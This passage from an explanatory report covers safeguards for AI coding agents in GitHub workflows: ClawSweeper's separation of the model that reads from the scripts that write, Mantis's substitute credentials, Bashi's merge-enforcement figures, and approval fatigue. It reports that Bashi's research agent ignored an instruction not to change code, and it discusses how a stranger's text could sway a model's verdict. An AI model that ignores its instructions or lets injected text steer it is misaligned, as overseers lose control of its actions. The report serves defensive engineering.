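The switches applied to the whole bot, so turning one on for a single job also turned it on for other jobs. According to the guide, operators should not reset every switch afterwards, because another maintainer might still need one on. A permission that covered one pull request and expired by itself would avoid this problem.

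OpenClaw has since retired the repair and automerge commands, according to the *clawsweeper* README. Maintainers can still ask the bot to review an item, explain a result or stop. The README still describes capacity reserved for repair work, so some of the old system may remain.

#### Reading and writing in separate steps

ClawSweeper has to read text from strangers, so OpenClaw separates the model that reads from the scripts that write:

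1. A scanner checks the proposed change and the model's prompt for passwords and keys. If it finds one that it can't clear, the review doesn't start.
2. Codex, the reviewing model, reads the item with a GitHub token that can't write and expires within an hour. It can fetch pages from a short list of sites but can't send data to them in the usual ways, such as by submitting a form.
3. Codex produces a structured report. If it has left any changes in the code, the review fails.
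4. After Codex has finished, a separate job receives a token that can write. It checks that the report is intact and then posts the comment.
5. Before closing an item, a script checks it again on GitHub. It acts only if the item hasn't changed, the model was highly confident and the reason is on a fixed list.

The scripts close at most 40 items in a batch, partly so that they finish before their token expires. If ClawSweeper's own account lacks a permission, the job fails instead of using a person's token.

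This separation keeps the write token away from the model, but a stranger's text could still influence the model's verdict and therefore the comment the script posts. The fixed list of reasons limits which items the bot can wrongly close. A review also never counts as a maintainer's approval.

The protection is weaker when OpenClaw runs the review instead of Codex. That setup removes GitHub tokens but has no network filter or file sandbox. It relies on an instruction to keep the agent from changing the code, and Bashi's research agent ignored a similar instruction.

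### How Mantis keeps credentials from the tested code

The versions of OpenClaw that Mantis tests need to connect to a messaging account, but nobody may have reviewed their code yet. OpenClaw describes a design for Telegram that keeps the real credentials in a separate program, the controller:

1. The controller borrows a test account for one run and keeps its login and the bot's real token.
2. It starts the proposed version in a disposable container on an internal network and gives it a temporary substitute for the token.
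3. The proposed version sends its Telegram requests through a restricted proxy, which can forward direct messages.
4. The controller plays the user, records what the bot does and removes known private values from the record.
5. If the permission for the run expires or somebody withdraws it, the controller stops sending messages and the proxy stops forwarding requests.

If the proposed code prints its token in a public log, it reveals only the substitute. The container also has no GitHub token and can't control other containers on the machine.

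The isolation limits what Mantis can test. Its Telegram test doesn't cover group chats, media or unrestricted agent commands, and it only simulates the bot's registration. OpenClaw also warns that merging the documentation doesn't activate the setup, which needs trusted workflows and a matching version of ClawSweeper's service.

Mantis's Slack test is less strict. It passes a borrowed test account's real tokens to the virtual machine where the proposed version runs, so faulty code there could leak them. The token for the pool of test accounts stays outside that machine, which would limit the damage from a leak.

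One of the Discord workflows checks the version before it uses any secrets. It accepts code from the main history, a release or the latest commit of an open pull request. An open pull request may include code a stranger has just written, so the maintainer who starts the test should read the change first.

### What has been measured

Bashi provides the clearest measurement. Before its rules applied to administrators, 103 of 391 merges (26%) had both a valid approval and a passing check on the final revision. In the two weeks from 3 October, all 263 merges into the protected main code had both, but only one of seven merges into unprotected working branches did.

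This shows that the repository enforced its rule. It doesn't show that fewer faults reached customers or that a person made each decision.

| Safeguard | What somebody has checked | What rests on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Branch protection | Bashi compared merges with and without enforcement | That it leads to better code |
| Network limits and read-only code | ClawSweeper's setup tests both before it can publish a Codex review | How much harm they prevent |
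| Merge script that reads the required check | Bashi used it after its script misread four results | How often it prevents a bad merge |
| Separate agent accounts and a person's approval | Manji proposes them but hadn't tested them at Bashi | That they would restore a real second decision |
| Drafts, workflow approval and hidden-text filters | GitHub explains their purpose but gives no figures | How many failures they prevent |
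| Substitute tokens | OpenClaw describes the design but gives no failure counts | How many leaks they prevent |

The lack of figures matters less for substitute tokens than for human approval. A container that never receives the real token can't print it, so the argument for substitute tokens is strong without an experiment. The benefit of human approval depends on how carefully people read what they approve, which has to be measured.

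### Delay, approval fatigue and maintenance

GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that waiting for someone to approve workflows delays finding out whether Copilot's tests pass. A bug fix may take several attempts, and each new push can mean another wait. On a small team, requiring a second reviewer can block work entirely. A developer who works alone and requires one approval can't supply it for changes she asked Copilot to make.

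People also approve less carefully when requests are frequent. If Copilot opens 20 pull requests a day and pushes to each one four times, a person may have to approve 80 workflow runs. At two minutes each, that would take two hours and 40 minutes. Someone with other work may well start approving runs without reading, and then the approval step causes delay without adding much protection.

Bashi's figures don't show whether its engineers had reached that point. Accounts gave a median of 6.5 approvals on days when they approved anything. Reviewers requested changes on 5.2% of pull requests after the team adopted the rule, compared with 2.7% before, but those are only 18 and 12 pull requests.

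A team can reduce the number of approval requests by removing secrets and write access from its ordinary tests and letting those tests run automatically. People would then approve only tests that use live accounts and changes to protected files. This depends on the ordinary tests having no privileged access, so somebody has to check their settings whenever the workflow changes.

The safeguards need maintenance too. ClawSweeper's scanner flagged some Git identifiers as Cloudflare keys, so its developers added a check to clear them. The scanner still blocks any review in which it finds a Postgres password, even one made up for a test. OpenClaw also retired a separate service for reviewing individual commits after a month without a successful run. An unused service may still hold credentials, so whoever retires it should revoke them.
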